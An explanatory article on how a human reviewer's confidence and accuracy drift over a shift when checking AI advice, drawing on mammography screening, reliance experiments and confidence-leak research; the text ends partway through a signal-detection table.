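# How AI advice should account for an overseer's drifting confidence across a shift

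## What is confidence drift, and why does it matter when a person checks an AI?

Confidence drift happens when a person grows more or less confident over a series of decisions, though no change in their accuracy justifies it. It matters when someone works through a long queue of cases with an AI system's advice on each one, such as a radiologist reading scans, a moderator ruling on posts, a security analyst sorting alerts, or an engineer approving an AI agent's actions. This person, called the overseer or reviewer, checks the advice and can accept or override it. A shift is one continuous working period in which an overseer decides many cases in order. During a shift, confidence in one decision can carry over to the next, and accuracy can fall, but confidence and accuracy don't necessarily change together.

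Radiologists in Germany's breast-cancer screening programme read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 of these radiologists at 12 sites, who chose for each examination whether to use an AI system. When they used it, the system could advise them at two points. Before they opened an examination, the worklist showed the tag "normal" if the model rated the examination highly unsuspicious, as it did for 59% of those in the AI group. After they judged an examination unsuspicious, an alert appeared if the model rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the region of concern, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds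 for those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds for those with an alert.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Human readers also sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. In those 20 cases a person caught the AI's error, although some of these readers may never have seen the tag, since each examination had two readers and one of them could work without the AI.

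An AI can also give advice while the person is reading. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists read prostate scans with and without an AI system. Their scores were about equally consistent with and without its help, but residents tended to give higher likelihood scores when they had it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI supplied the first of two readings. When the first reading was wrong, the human second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from the AI rather than from a colleague. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

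Unless the overseer answers before seeing the AI's advice, there is no record of what they thought, or how sure they were, before the AI influenced them. Most of the experiments below therefore have the person answer first.

### Confidence, accuracy and reliance

Confidence here means an overseer's own estimate of the chance that a particular decision they made is right. Accuracy is how often their decisions are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated overseer is right on about 80% of the decisions they make with 80% confidence. AI systems can report confidence on the same scale, and their calibration can be judged the same way.

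A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which Ma, Shi and colleagues applied to people in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). They sorted a person's decisions into bins by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A reviewer who feels 85% sure of everything and is right 75% of the time has an error of 0.10.

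Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions and adds that a person who accepts everything an accurate system proposes may score well without relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. Researchers count these failures in different ways. Ma and colleagues count as over-reliance every wrong final answer on a case where the AI was wrong, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided. A stricter count includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

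Accuracy drift is a change over a run of cases in how often the overseer is right. Accuracy drift and confidence drift can each happen without the other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *As Confidence Aligns* that if a person's accuracy stays the same, any change in their confidence alters their calibration.

### How confidence turns into overrides

In the simplest model, an overseer keeps their own answer if their confidence is above some threshold and otherwise takes the AI's. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) sets out this model and reports data on how far people follow it. In the study, 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI prediction and gave a final answer.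 When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to its answer 23.2% of the time for decisions in the more confident half and 42.3% of the time for those in the less confident half.

Unsure participants were more likely than confident ones to switch to the AI's answer, but even they mostly kept their own. Of the advice they disagreed with, confident participants accepted 27.9% when it was correct and 20.9% when it was wrong. Unsure participants accepted more of both kinds, 41.2% of the correct advice and 43.2% of the wrong, and showed no visible ability to tell them apart.

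Other experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own first answer (odds ratio 0.58), though the analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. Confidence also affects whether people consult an AI at all. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who trusted their own planning more asked for advice less often.

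The person's view of the AI matters at least as much as their self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people make 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting a simulated AI answer it. More self-confident participants handed over less often, but belief in the AI's accuracy had the larger effect (coefficients of −1.54 and 1.92 in the same model). Participants chose before seeing the AI's answer, which is slightly different from overriding it, but the result suggests that overseers compare how sure they feel with how reliable the AI seems, and tend to override when their confidence in themselves is greater. If so, drift in self-confidence will change how many AI errors they catch, even if the AI and the cases stay the same.

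The damage from poor calibration is harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues found that among 94 people predicting strangers' incomes, those with larger calibration errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). Lack of skill could explain part of these correlations. People who are bad at the task tend to be overconfident and also make more wrong final decisions, which both reliance measures count.

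### The reviewer example

Suppose a reviewer decides yes/no cases and is right 85% of the time early in the shift and 75% late. The AI is right 80% of the time throughout and reports 80% confidence, so it is well calibrated for the whole shift. Assume also that their errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following counts.

| Per 100 cases | Early in the shift | Late in the shift |
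|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 60 |
| Only the reviewer right | 17 | 15 |
| Only the AI right | 12 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 5 |

Early in the shift, the reviewer and the AI disagree on 29 cases, and the reviewer is right on 17 of them, or 59%. Late in the shift, they disagree on 35, and the reviewer is right on 15, or 43%. With no other information about a case, the AI is now more likely than the reviewer to be right when they disagree.

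The theory of weighted voting gives the same result. Nitzan and Paroush showed that when independent judges answer a yes/no question, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates this result. The AI's judgement therefore has a weight of 1.39 throughout the shift, while the reviewer's falls from 1.73 early to 1.10 late. With only two judges, the one with the larger weight decides each disagreement, so the reviewer should prevail early and the AI late. The AI's confidence was accurate at both ends of the shift, but it did not reflect this change because only the reviewer's accuracy had changed.

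This argument relies heavily on independence between the reviewer and the AI. Independence is most plausible when the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's output, but even then both may struggle with the same cases. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn the stated probabilities of perfectly calibrated parties into a yes/no answer. They proved that, without independence, any such rule can do worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party.

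"Follow whoever is surer" is such a rule, and it can fail. Suppose a reviewer feels 80% sure of every case but is right on 65% of the hard half and 95% of the easy half. The reviewer is right 80% of the time overall, so they are calibrated on average, but they are overconfident on the hard half and underconfident on the easy half. Suppose the AI reports 70% confidence on the hard half and 90% on the easy half, and is right exactly that often, which also makes 80% overall. Following the surer party means taking the reviewer's answers on the hard half (65% right) and the AI's on the easy half (90% right). The combined accuracy is 77.5%, which is worse than either alone.

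### Steady or falling

Confidence and accuracy can each hold steady or fall over the shift, which makes four combinations. In the table, a hypothetical reviewer starts at 85% on both, ends at 75% on whatever falls, and overrides the AI whenever their confidence is above its 80%.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Late in the shift, the reviewer | Final answers right, per 100 | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
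| Steady | Steady | keeps their own answer | 85 | No |
| Falls | Steady | defers to the AI | 80 | Yes: over-reliance |
| Steady | Falls | keeps their own answer | 75 | Yes: under-reliance |
| Falls | Falls | defers to the AI | 80 | Not through miscalibration, but the reviewer catches no AI errors |

When a reviewer's confidence falls but their accuracy stays the same, that is confidence drift in the strict sense. The reviewer is still better than the AI but no longer thinks so, and loses five correct answers per hundred by deferring to it. Confidence that rises without reason is also drift, and it leads to the opposite error, too many overrides.

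When accuracy falls but confidence stays steady, the loss is the same size relative to what the reviewer could have achieved (75 instead of 80), but the reviewer's confidence ratings show no change. Strictly speaking, this is accuracy drift without a matching change in confidence. When both fall together, the reviewer's doubts are well founded, and a system that "restored" their confidence to 85% would bring back the under-reliance in the row above. Falling confidence looks identical in the second and fourth rows, but the sensible response depends on accuracy, which confidence ratings alone do not reveal.

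### Why "trust the AI more when tired" does not follow

Late in the shift, the reviewer is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, so having the reviewer defer whenever their accuracy falls below 80% would raise the average. But a reviewer who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, and the final answers are the same as if nobody had reviewed them. Late in the shift the AI makes 20 errors per hundred cases, and the tired reviewer's own answer is right on 15 of them. The reviewer could therefore still correct three-quarters of the AI's mistakes, despite being less accurate overall.

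But those 15 cases are mixed in with 20 others in which the reviewer disagrees and is wrong. The final score is 80, plus the good overrides, minus the bad ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) generalizes this into a condition called Human Correction. When the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either one alone if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human overrides it.

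They also assembled clinical data, and two of their seven case studies happen to sit close to the two ends of the reviewer's shift. In the first, radiologists classified knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. Alone they were right 76% of the time against the AI's 80%, and in disagreements they were right 44% of the time, almost exactly the late-shift figure. They nonetheless kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. On 202 of those they were right and on 238 they were wrong, and the final decisions came out at 77%, below the AI alone. (Independence held up tolerably well: both parties were wrong on 5.4% of readings, where independent errors would give 4.7%.)

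In the second study, endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video with a real AI tool. Alone, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the tool 73%. When they disagreed, the endoscopists were right 58% of the time, much like the early-shift reviewer. They overrode the tool in 1,205 of 2,572 disagreements, fewer than half, and were right in 954 of those overrides. The final decisions were 80% correct, better than either alone. Neither study compared clinicians at different hours of a shift, and the tasks differ in many ways, so the contrast cannot isolate a cause. It does show that which recommendations clinicians override matters more than how many.

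Pushing people towards the AI does not make them more selective about when to follow it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Showing participants that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed made them follow the AI more. But the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so participants placed extra trust in good and bad advice alike.

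A tired reviewer needs confidence that still varies with the case. Suppose the late-shift 75% is an average over two equal groups of cases. In the first group, the reviewer is right 90% of the time and feels 90% sure, and in the second, both figures are 60%. The AI is right 80% of the time in both groups. Over 100 cases, a reviewer who overrides the AI only in the first group catches 9 of its 20 errors and introduces 4 new ones, so the pair reaches 85%, as good as the fresh reviewer working alone. The theorem of Peng and colleagues allows a stricter rule that is safe even when errors overlap, in which one party decides and the other steps in only when certain. This requires the certainty never to be misplaced, which few reviewers could promise at the end of a long day.

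Drift can destroy this advantage even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. If confidence falls by just over ten points in every case, the 90% cases drop below the AI's 80%, so the reviewer always defers and loses all 9 catches. If it rises by just over twenty points, the reviewer overrides the AI in every disagreement and the pair's accuracy falls to 75%.

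## Does confidence really drift over a run of decisions?

Dozens of experiments have found that confidence in one decision carries over to the next. But the influence of any single case fades quickly, so carry-over alone is unlikely to move a reviewer's confidence steadily up or down over a shift. A steady drift would require a cause that keeps acting in the same direction, such as a long run of easy or hard cases. In experiments that mix easy and hard cases at random, average confidence may show no trend.

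Most of the evidence comes from volunteers making quick judgements about dots, striped patterns or remembered words, without an AI. These tasks let researchers control the difficulty exactly and collect hundreds of confidence ratings from each person. But they are very different from a radiologist's or moderator's working day, and none of the experiments below followed professionals through a full shift.

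### Confidence leaks between unrelated judgements

*Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making* (Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues, 2015) called this carry-over confidence leak. In the first experiment, 26 people repeatedly saw a random mixture of 40 red and blue Xs and Os for one second. Each time, they decided whether there were more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for red and blue.

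The letters gave no clue to the colours, but each extra point of confidence about the letters went with an extra 0.22 points of confidence about the colours, after allowing for accuracy, response times and the difficulty of the colour task. The relationship was positive for all 26 people.

Accuracy hardly carried over from one question to the other, which suggests that wandering attention doesn't explain this pattern. Someone who barely looked at the display would do badly on both questions, as well as feel unsure of both. But people's sensitivity to colour (d′, a measure of how well someone tells two options apart) was 1.69 after a correct letter answer and 1.62 after a wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

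Habit was another possible explanation, because someone who has just pressed "4" may press it again. Rahnev and colleagues therefore looked at trials on which the two ratings differed. When one rating was a 4, the other was a 3 on 46% of these trials and a 1 on only 24%, so people who pressed a different key still tended to choose a nearby level of confidence. A second experiment, with 18 people, made the two responses as different as possible. They moved a mouse along a scale for one judgement, and for the other they used the keyboard either to answer or to decline and take a small guaranteed reward, which showed whether they felt sure without asking them. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.23 in the first experiment.

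Confidence in both judgements might also have risen or fallen together over the hour. To check, the researchers recalculated the correlation within stretches of 5 to 400 trials. A slow common trend would have made the correlation stronger in longer stretches, but stretch length made no difference.

The result most relevant to a long queue of cases came from varying the difficulty of the colour task while keeping the letter task equally hard. The colour task ran in blocks of 100 trials, with the more common colour on 23 of the 40 characters in hard blocks and 29 in easy ones. During the easy colour blocks, people were more confident about the letters but no more accurate. This is confidence drift in the strict sense, caused by a lasting change in the difficulty of a different judgement.

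Leak is also linked to less informative confidence. Across the first three experiments, people with more leak were worse at giving higher confidence ratings to their correct answers than to their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.36, or −0.26 without four outliers). Reviewers need this ability if they use their confidence to decide which AI recommendations to override. The correlation doesn't show that leak causes the problem, since people who are poor at judging their own answers might also be more easily influenced by the previous case.

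### Why confidence might carry over

Rahnev and colleagues explain leak as a reasonable assumption misapplied in the laboratory. Elsewhere, difficulty usually changes slowly. On a foggy day, for example, difficulty reading one road sign is a good reason to expect difficulty with the next. Their model expresses this assumption mathematically.

In the model, each case supplies some evidence *x*, which is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The evidence varies randomly around +μ or −μ, depending on which answer is correct, with a standard deviation of 1. A larger μ means clearer cases. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the first one is right:

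p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μx))

Someone who wants to report high confidence only when this probability reaches a threshold *t* therefore needs evidence of at least

c = ln(t / (1 − t)) / (2μ)

This takes less evidence when the cases are clearer. But people have to estimate μ, and in the model they use their last confidence rating as a clue. After a confident answer they expect clearer evidence and lower the cut-off *c*, and after an unsure one they raise it.

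Suppose μ is 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 69%, close to the 68% that people achieved on the letter task. The cut-off for feeling at least 75% sure is then 1.10. In the first experiment, a person with average leak who gave a rating one point above their usual level would expect the next judgement to be about 1.31 times as clear. They would lower the cut-off to 0.84, and so give 75% confidence to some answers with only a 70% chance of being right. Their answers, and therefore their accuracy, would not change, because the answers depend only on whether *x* is positive or negative.

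If difficulty comes in streaks, the same adjustment keeps confidence accurate. A moderator who has just removed twenty copies of an obvious scam has good reason to expect the next post to be easy too. The adjustment becomes an error when cases arrive in random order, or when an easy streak in one kind of case affects confidence about another kind.

Later evidence suggests that the model is incomplete. In the model, leak depends only on how confident the person was, not on which answer they gave. Bocheva, Xue and Rahnev, in *Serial effects in choice and confidence modulate each other* (2026), found that the answer also matters. In perception experiments, an extra point of confidence on one trial predicted an extra 0.32 points on the next if the person gave the same answer again, but only 0.13 if they switched. In memory experiments, the figures were 0.17 and about zero.

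They prefer the "sticky evidence" explanation from Kantner and colleagues (2019), in which some of the evidence from one case lingers and mixes with the evidence from the next, more so when the cases are similar. If this is right, the main risk in a reviewer's queue comes from consecutive cases that look alike. If people are instead estimating difficulty, any change in difficulty could affect their confidence in everything that follows.

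### How long the carry-over lasts

Bocheva and colleagues reanalysed 26 experiments with 1,876 participants in total. Sixteen involved perception, such as deciding which way a striped pattern tilted, and ten involved memory, such as deciding whether a word had appeared on an earlier list. Stimuli appeared in random order. All 26 experiments showed confidence leak. On average, a one-point difference in confidence on one trial predicted a difference of 0.24 points on the next in perception tasks and 0.10 points in memory tasks. People also tended to repeat their previous answer, an example of serial dependence, but this effect was much smaller (0.05 and 0.03).

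To extend these figures to a longer run, suppose that each case directly affects confidence only in the next one. The first case can then influence the third only through the second, so its effect shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

| Cases later | Influence remaining, perception | Influence remaining, memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.001% |

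After five cases, less than a thousandth of the original influence remains, so a reviewer who felt very sure of a case at nine o'clock will not feel surer of the cases at noon because of it.

In a run of easy cases, though, each new case adds to what remains from the previous ones. Suppose that each easy case directly raises confidence by 10 points. Confidence is then 10 points higher than usual on the first case, 12.4 on the second and almost 13 on the third. It levels off at about 13.2 points above usual, because 10/(1 − 0.24) is about 13.2. With the memory figure of 0.10, it levels off at 11.1. After the run ends, confidence is still about 3 points higher than usual on the first ordinary case and less than 1 point higher on the second.

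The reviewer described earlier stopped making useful overrides when confidence fell by just over ten points without reason. If a run of hard cases justifies a ten-point fall, leak adds about three more points, and only those three are drift. For leak to add ten points, the cases themselves would have to move confidence by more than 30. This estimate is rough because it treats ratings on short scales as percentages, but it suggests that leak would usually add to some other cause of drift rather than be the main one.

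The measurements at longer distances broadly agree with this. Bocheva and colleagues found that carry-over was substantially weaker from five and ten trials back than from one. But in perception tasks, carry-over from five trials back still differed detectably depending on whether the person had given the same answer on both trials. This difference was much smaller than at one trial back. Memory tasks showed no such difference at five trials back, and neither kind of task showed one at ten. A pure chain would retain less than 0.1% of the influence after five trials, which is too little to detect, so either a case can affect several later ones directly or confidence also fluctuates slowly for other reasons.

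Slow fluctuations would also raise the figure of 0.24. If someone is generally more confident for half an hour, neighbouring ratings will resemble each other even if neither influences the other. A smaller study, *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues, 2020), predicted each rating from the seven before it and found that the influence of the most recent one was 0.15 among people who had taken a placebo. The task and rating scale were different, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.24 does not measure the effect of slow fluctuations, but slow fluctuations would produce a gap in this direction.

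### Runs of easy or hard cases

Experiments that control the order of cases test the effect of difficulty more directly. In *Visual confidence depends on serial task difficulty*, Law and Lee (2019) asked people to judge the direction of moving dots and placed either easy or hard trials before trials of medium difficulty. People were more confident about the medium trials after easy trials than after hard ones, although they were equally accurate. In *Metacognitive adaptation revealed in serial dependence of visual confidence judgments*, Ng, Law and colleagues (2021) adjusted the difficulty to each person's ability and found the same effect after one or two easy or hard trials.

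Both groups also replaced the confidence rating on the trial before the medium one with a judgment of how fast the dots were moving. The effect became significantly weaker in Law and Lee's experiment and disappeared in Ng and colleagues' experiment. If the effect depends on giving an explicit rating, overseers who only accept or reject an AI's recommendation may show less of it than these experiments suggest, and asking them to rate their confidence in every decision could cause some of the drift that the ratings are meant to detect.

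The evidence on this point conflicts. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026), a review of cases where confidence and accuracy diverge, cites a 2021 experiment by Aguilar-Lleyda and colleagues in which confidence leaked even though participants were not asked for a rating on the earlier task. How people respond may also matter. In one experiment in *Effects of motor response pattern on serial dependence*, easy trials raised later confidence only when participants used a mouse on both trials. This is some evidence against the idea that leak is purely a belief about difficulty, although leak still occurred when Rahnev and colleagues used two very different response methods.

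Bocheva and colleagues compared pairs of trials in seven further experiments that varied the contrast of the images. The relationship between successive ratings was 0.40 when both trials were equally difficult and 0.20 when the difficulty changed. Two easy trials get similar ratings partly because both are easy, so some of the 0.40 is not carry-over. Using 0.40 for a long run of similar cases would raise the multiplier from 1.3 to about 1.7, but this would overstate the effect of carry-over.

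The mixture of cases can also affect confidence, even when they come in random order. Rahnev's review describes "criterion attraction", in which people who switch between two tasks begin to use similar cut-offs for both. Under the formula above, clear cases need a low cut-off and unclear cases a high one, so a compromise makes people underconfident about the clear cases and overconfident about the unclear ones, even if their accuracy doesn't change. A reviewer whose queue switches from one type of case to a mixture of two could therefore become miscalibrated on both, while their average confidence still looked about right.

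### Other causes that last

The beginning of a session can affect confidence for longer than leak would. In a 2024 study by Van Marcke and colleagues that Rahnev also reviews, the researchers told some participants during training that they were doing better than other people, and told others that they were doing worse. The feedback was false and randomly assigned, but it affected participants' confidence in the test that followed, without affecting their accuracy. Making the training easier or harder had an equivalent effect. The participants seem to have formed a general opinion of their own ability and kept it, which is different from carrying confidence from one case to the next.

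Confidence learnt from experience can persist after circumstances change. Boldt and colleagues (2019) had people learn, without being told, that certain cues signalled easy or hard trials. When the cues unexpectedly switched meanings, the old meanings still affected people's confidence but not their accuracy. An overseer who has learnt that one source sends easy cases might likewise stay confident about its cases after they stop being easy.

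Confidence might also drift because of fluency, the psychologists' term for a feeling of ease. In one of the older memory studies in the review, people felt more confident that they would remember words printed in larger type, although the size had almost no effect on how many they recalled. If practice makes reviewing feel easier, confidence might similarly rise over a shift even if accuracy does not. O'Connor and Cheema (2018) found in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* that as people evaluated more items, judging felt easier and their ratings became more favourable. But the study measured how highly people rated the items, so it doesn't show that they became more certain of their judgments.

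AI advice could be another lasting cause, because an assistant comments on every case and may use the same confident tone all day.

### Confidence over a whole session

If drift needs a lasting cause, confidence should stay fairly level when easy and hard cases come in random order. *Characterising time-on-task effects on oscillatory and aperiodic EEG components* (Kopčanová, Thut and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test. Thirty-six people judged 900 briefly flashed characters, saying each time whether they had seen a letter or a number and then whether they felt confident. The characters had five levels of contrast, which were shuffled within each of five blocks, and participants received no feedback after the practice trials. The experiment took two to two and a half hours, including breaks and fitting the electrodes.

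People answered faster as the session went on. They were also more accurate in the second and third blocks than in the first, probably because of practice. But the proportion of confident answers did not change significantly from block to block (p = 0.28).

This result counts against the idea that confidence inevitably rises or falls with time. It also gives little support to fluency as a general cause of drift, since participants' faster responses suggest that the task was becoming easier, yet their confidence did not rise. However, a yes/no measure of confidence is coarse, and a sample of 36 could easily miss a small trend. The study also did not test exhaustion, since participants had slept 7.3 hours on average, could rest as long as they liked between blocks and did not get worse at the task.

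People's alpha waves grew stronger over the session, dropped after each break and then built up again. Earlier studies link these waves, a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second, to fatigue and lapses of attention, so the change may partly reflect tiredness. Even so, people's accuracy improved and their confidence stayed about the same.

Confidence that stays level can still be a problem. These participants became more accurate early in the session, but their confidence did not rise to match. The same mismatch would do more harm if accuracy were falling, because a reviewer who did not notice the decline would override the AI too often.

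Confidence does not stay stable in every experiment. In *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, people learned to control a simulated sugar factory, and their confidence changed significantly from block to block. Most of the change seemed to come from participants who did the whole task in one session. The effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation in confidence ratings. Participants were also still learning the task, so some change in confidence may have been reasonable.

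Confidence can also drift up and down without an overall trend. Desender, Boldt and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, found slow fluctuations in both confidence and response times while people judged moving dots. Slower fluctuations were larger than faster ones, and there was no single typical duration. This pattern would not arise if each judgment directly influenced only the next one, because those effects die out after a few trials.

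Desender and colleagues suspect that changes in alertness, motivation or attention cause these slow swings. Someone who becomes less alert takes in less reliable evidence, so their accuracy and confidence should fall together. If so, much of the variation in confidence is justified and does not count as confidence drift.

People can also become worse at judging which of their decisions are right without their average confidence changing. Reyes and colleagues gave 46 men either a placebo or hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of the stress hormone cortisol, before testing them on 300 visual judgements. The two groups had similar average confidence and, apart from a temporary improvement with the drug, performed about equally well. But in the first three of the five blocks, the hydrocortisone group's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants did not report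 feeling more stressed. The study did not test tiredness or ordinary work stress, but it shows that a reviewer's confidence could look steady on average while becoming a poorer guide to which decisions need a second look.

### How confidence affects the next decision

Drift could eventually affect accuracy too, because people partly use their confidence to decide how carefully to approach the next case. Desender and colleagues studied this in three experiments where participants got no external feedback, so they could judge their performance only by how sure they felt. The researchers used a standard model of quick decisions, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary. A more distant boundary makes the person slower but more accurate.

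In the first experiment, 28 people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their answers on a scale from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong". After an answer they thought was wrong, they were more cautious on the next trial. The estimated distance between the boundaries grew by 0.26, about an eighth of its average value. The increase also appeared when the researchers looked only at correct answers, so feeling wrong was enough to make people more careful. To separate this reaction from the slow fluctuations, the researchers subtracted the relationship between caution on a trial and confidence on the trial after it, because later confidence could not have influenced earlier caution.

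People reliably slowed down when they believed they had made a mistake, but feeling unsure had a much less consistent effect. Low confidence increased caution slightly in the first experiment (by 0.08), had no clear effect in the second and reduced caution in the third. A simpler measure, response time multiplied by accuracy, showed no difference between low and high confidence in any of the three experiments.

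Overconfidence may therefore do more damage in an overseer than the same amount of underconfidence. An overconfident reviewer will notice fewer of their own mistakes and so slow down less often. An underconfident reviewer may simply defer to the AI rather than take more care. This is an inference from decisions that took a second or two, and a doctor or security analyst has other reasons to be careful, including the consequences of a mistake.

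## Does accuracy fall over a shift in real work?

Accuracy does not reliably fall over a shift. Radiologists reading long batches of mammograms raise fewer false alarms as they go, and the share of cancers they find stays the same or falls slightly. Some studies of night work and of less experienced readers find more errors, but a large test of telephone nurses found no sign of decision fatigue. Confidence that stays level, as it did in the long experiment with letters and numbers, is therefore harmful only in some jobs.

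Errors over a shift can follow three different patterns. In a general decline, the overseer gets worse at telling one kind of case from another. In a move towards the default, they tell cases apart as well as before but give the usual or easy answer more often, so they make more of one kind of mistake and fewer of another. In the third pattern, the previous case influences the judgement of the current one, which can cause errors at any hour without producing a trend.

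### Time of day and night work

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 readings of mammogram test sets. The readers were radiologists at conference workshops, who worked in two-hour sessions between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. (Diagnostic Imaging, *Reading Mammograms?*, 2020). Each set had 60 cases, 40 of them normal. Readers correctly cleared 82.74% of the normal cases (their specificity) between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, which is four or five more false alarms per reader in the later session.

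This is weak evidence that radiologists tire over a morning. Specificity was back at 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m., then fell again to 73.95% between 4 and 6. The readers also appear to have been different people at each hour, since there were 197 radiologists and 197 readings. The researchers adjusted for experience and specialist training, but people who choose a late-morning slot at a conference may differ in other ways. The researchers ruled out fatigue because a two-hour session is so unlike a working day. The hour made no significant difference to how many cancers readers found, so the late-morning readers may have been more willing to call something suspicious. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* also compared groups of radiologists at different hours and found no significant differences.

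Experience may matter more than how long someone has been working. *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (Alshabibi, 2022) describes another part of the same project, in which ten radiologists read 60 cases without a break. The experienced ones improved towards the end and the less experienced ones got worse. The Hospitalist reported a similar pattern in everyday screening. In a study of more than 97,000 mammograms, Bernstein and colleagues found that less experienced radiologists recalled more women, and raised more false alarms, when they had worked more hours that day. But in Alshabibi's thesis, less experienced readers who had been awake for under two hours found fewer lesions than those who had been awake for eight to ten.

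Findings on night work are mixed. Yee (2020), in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, reported that both fully qualified radiologists and trainees made more errors on body CT scans during evening and night shifts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no such rise in emergency radiology, where senior staff corrected night-time reports slightly less often than daytime ones. Those radiologists had fewer reports to write at night (about 20 an hour instead of 26), worked at most 12 hours at a stretch and had a day's rest before each night shift. *Resident faculty overnight discrepancy rates* (2021) followed trainees through seven nights in a row and found no convincing trend in how often a senior doctor disagreed with their reports.

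The clearest sign of decline among trainees comes from a study cited in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*. It compared 117,402 draft reports with the versions that senior radiologists approved, scoring each pair from 0 to 1, where 1 means no edits. On Fridays the average score fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m., and scores rose for a while after lunch breaks. Edits are an imperfect measure of mistakes, since a senior doctor may rewrite a clumsy sentence in a correct report. *Fatigue in radiology* notes that many tools measure tiredness, but very little research connects their scores to missed findings or error rates.

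### Position in the queue

Breast screening offers better evidence, because each reader makes thousands of decisions and later diagnoses show who had cancer. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 readers in England who examined the mammograms of 1.07 million women. The study numbered each reader's cases from their last break of at least 20 minutes. Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The cancer detection rate did not change significantly.

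The data came from a trial in which some second readers worked through the list in reverse. First and second readers both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the list do not explain the fall in recalls.

The change in cancer detection was not statistically significant, but a small decline is still possible. The odds of finding a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall in the odds of roughly 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

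The best estimate is close to the result of a Norwegian study. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After adjustment for the time of day and the day of the week, the rate of correctly flagged cancers fell by 10%, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth case in a batch to 3.6 at the 200th. The two studies' estimates are therefore similar, although one study reports no significant decline and the other a small one. The Norwegian figures leave out cancers that both readers missed.

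To tell a general decline from a shift towards the default, researchers separate the ability to distinguish cases (d′, the measure from the confidence-leak experiments) from the cut-off for raising an alarm (c). Both come from the same two percentages:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader flags, and z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher c means that the reader needs stronger signs before flagging a case. Applying the formulas to the Norwegian estimates gives this:

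| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th case | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th case | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th case | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

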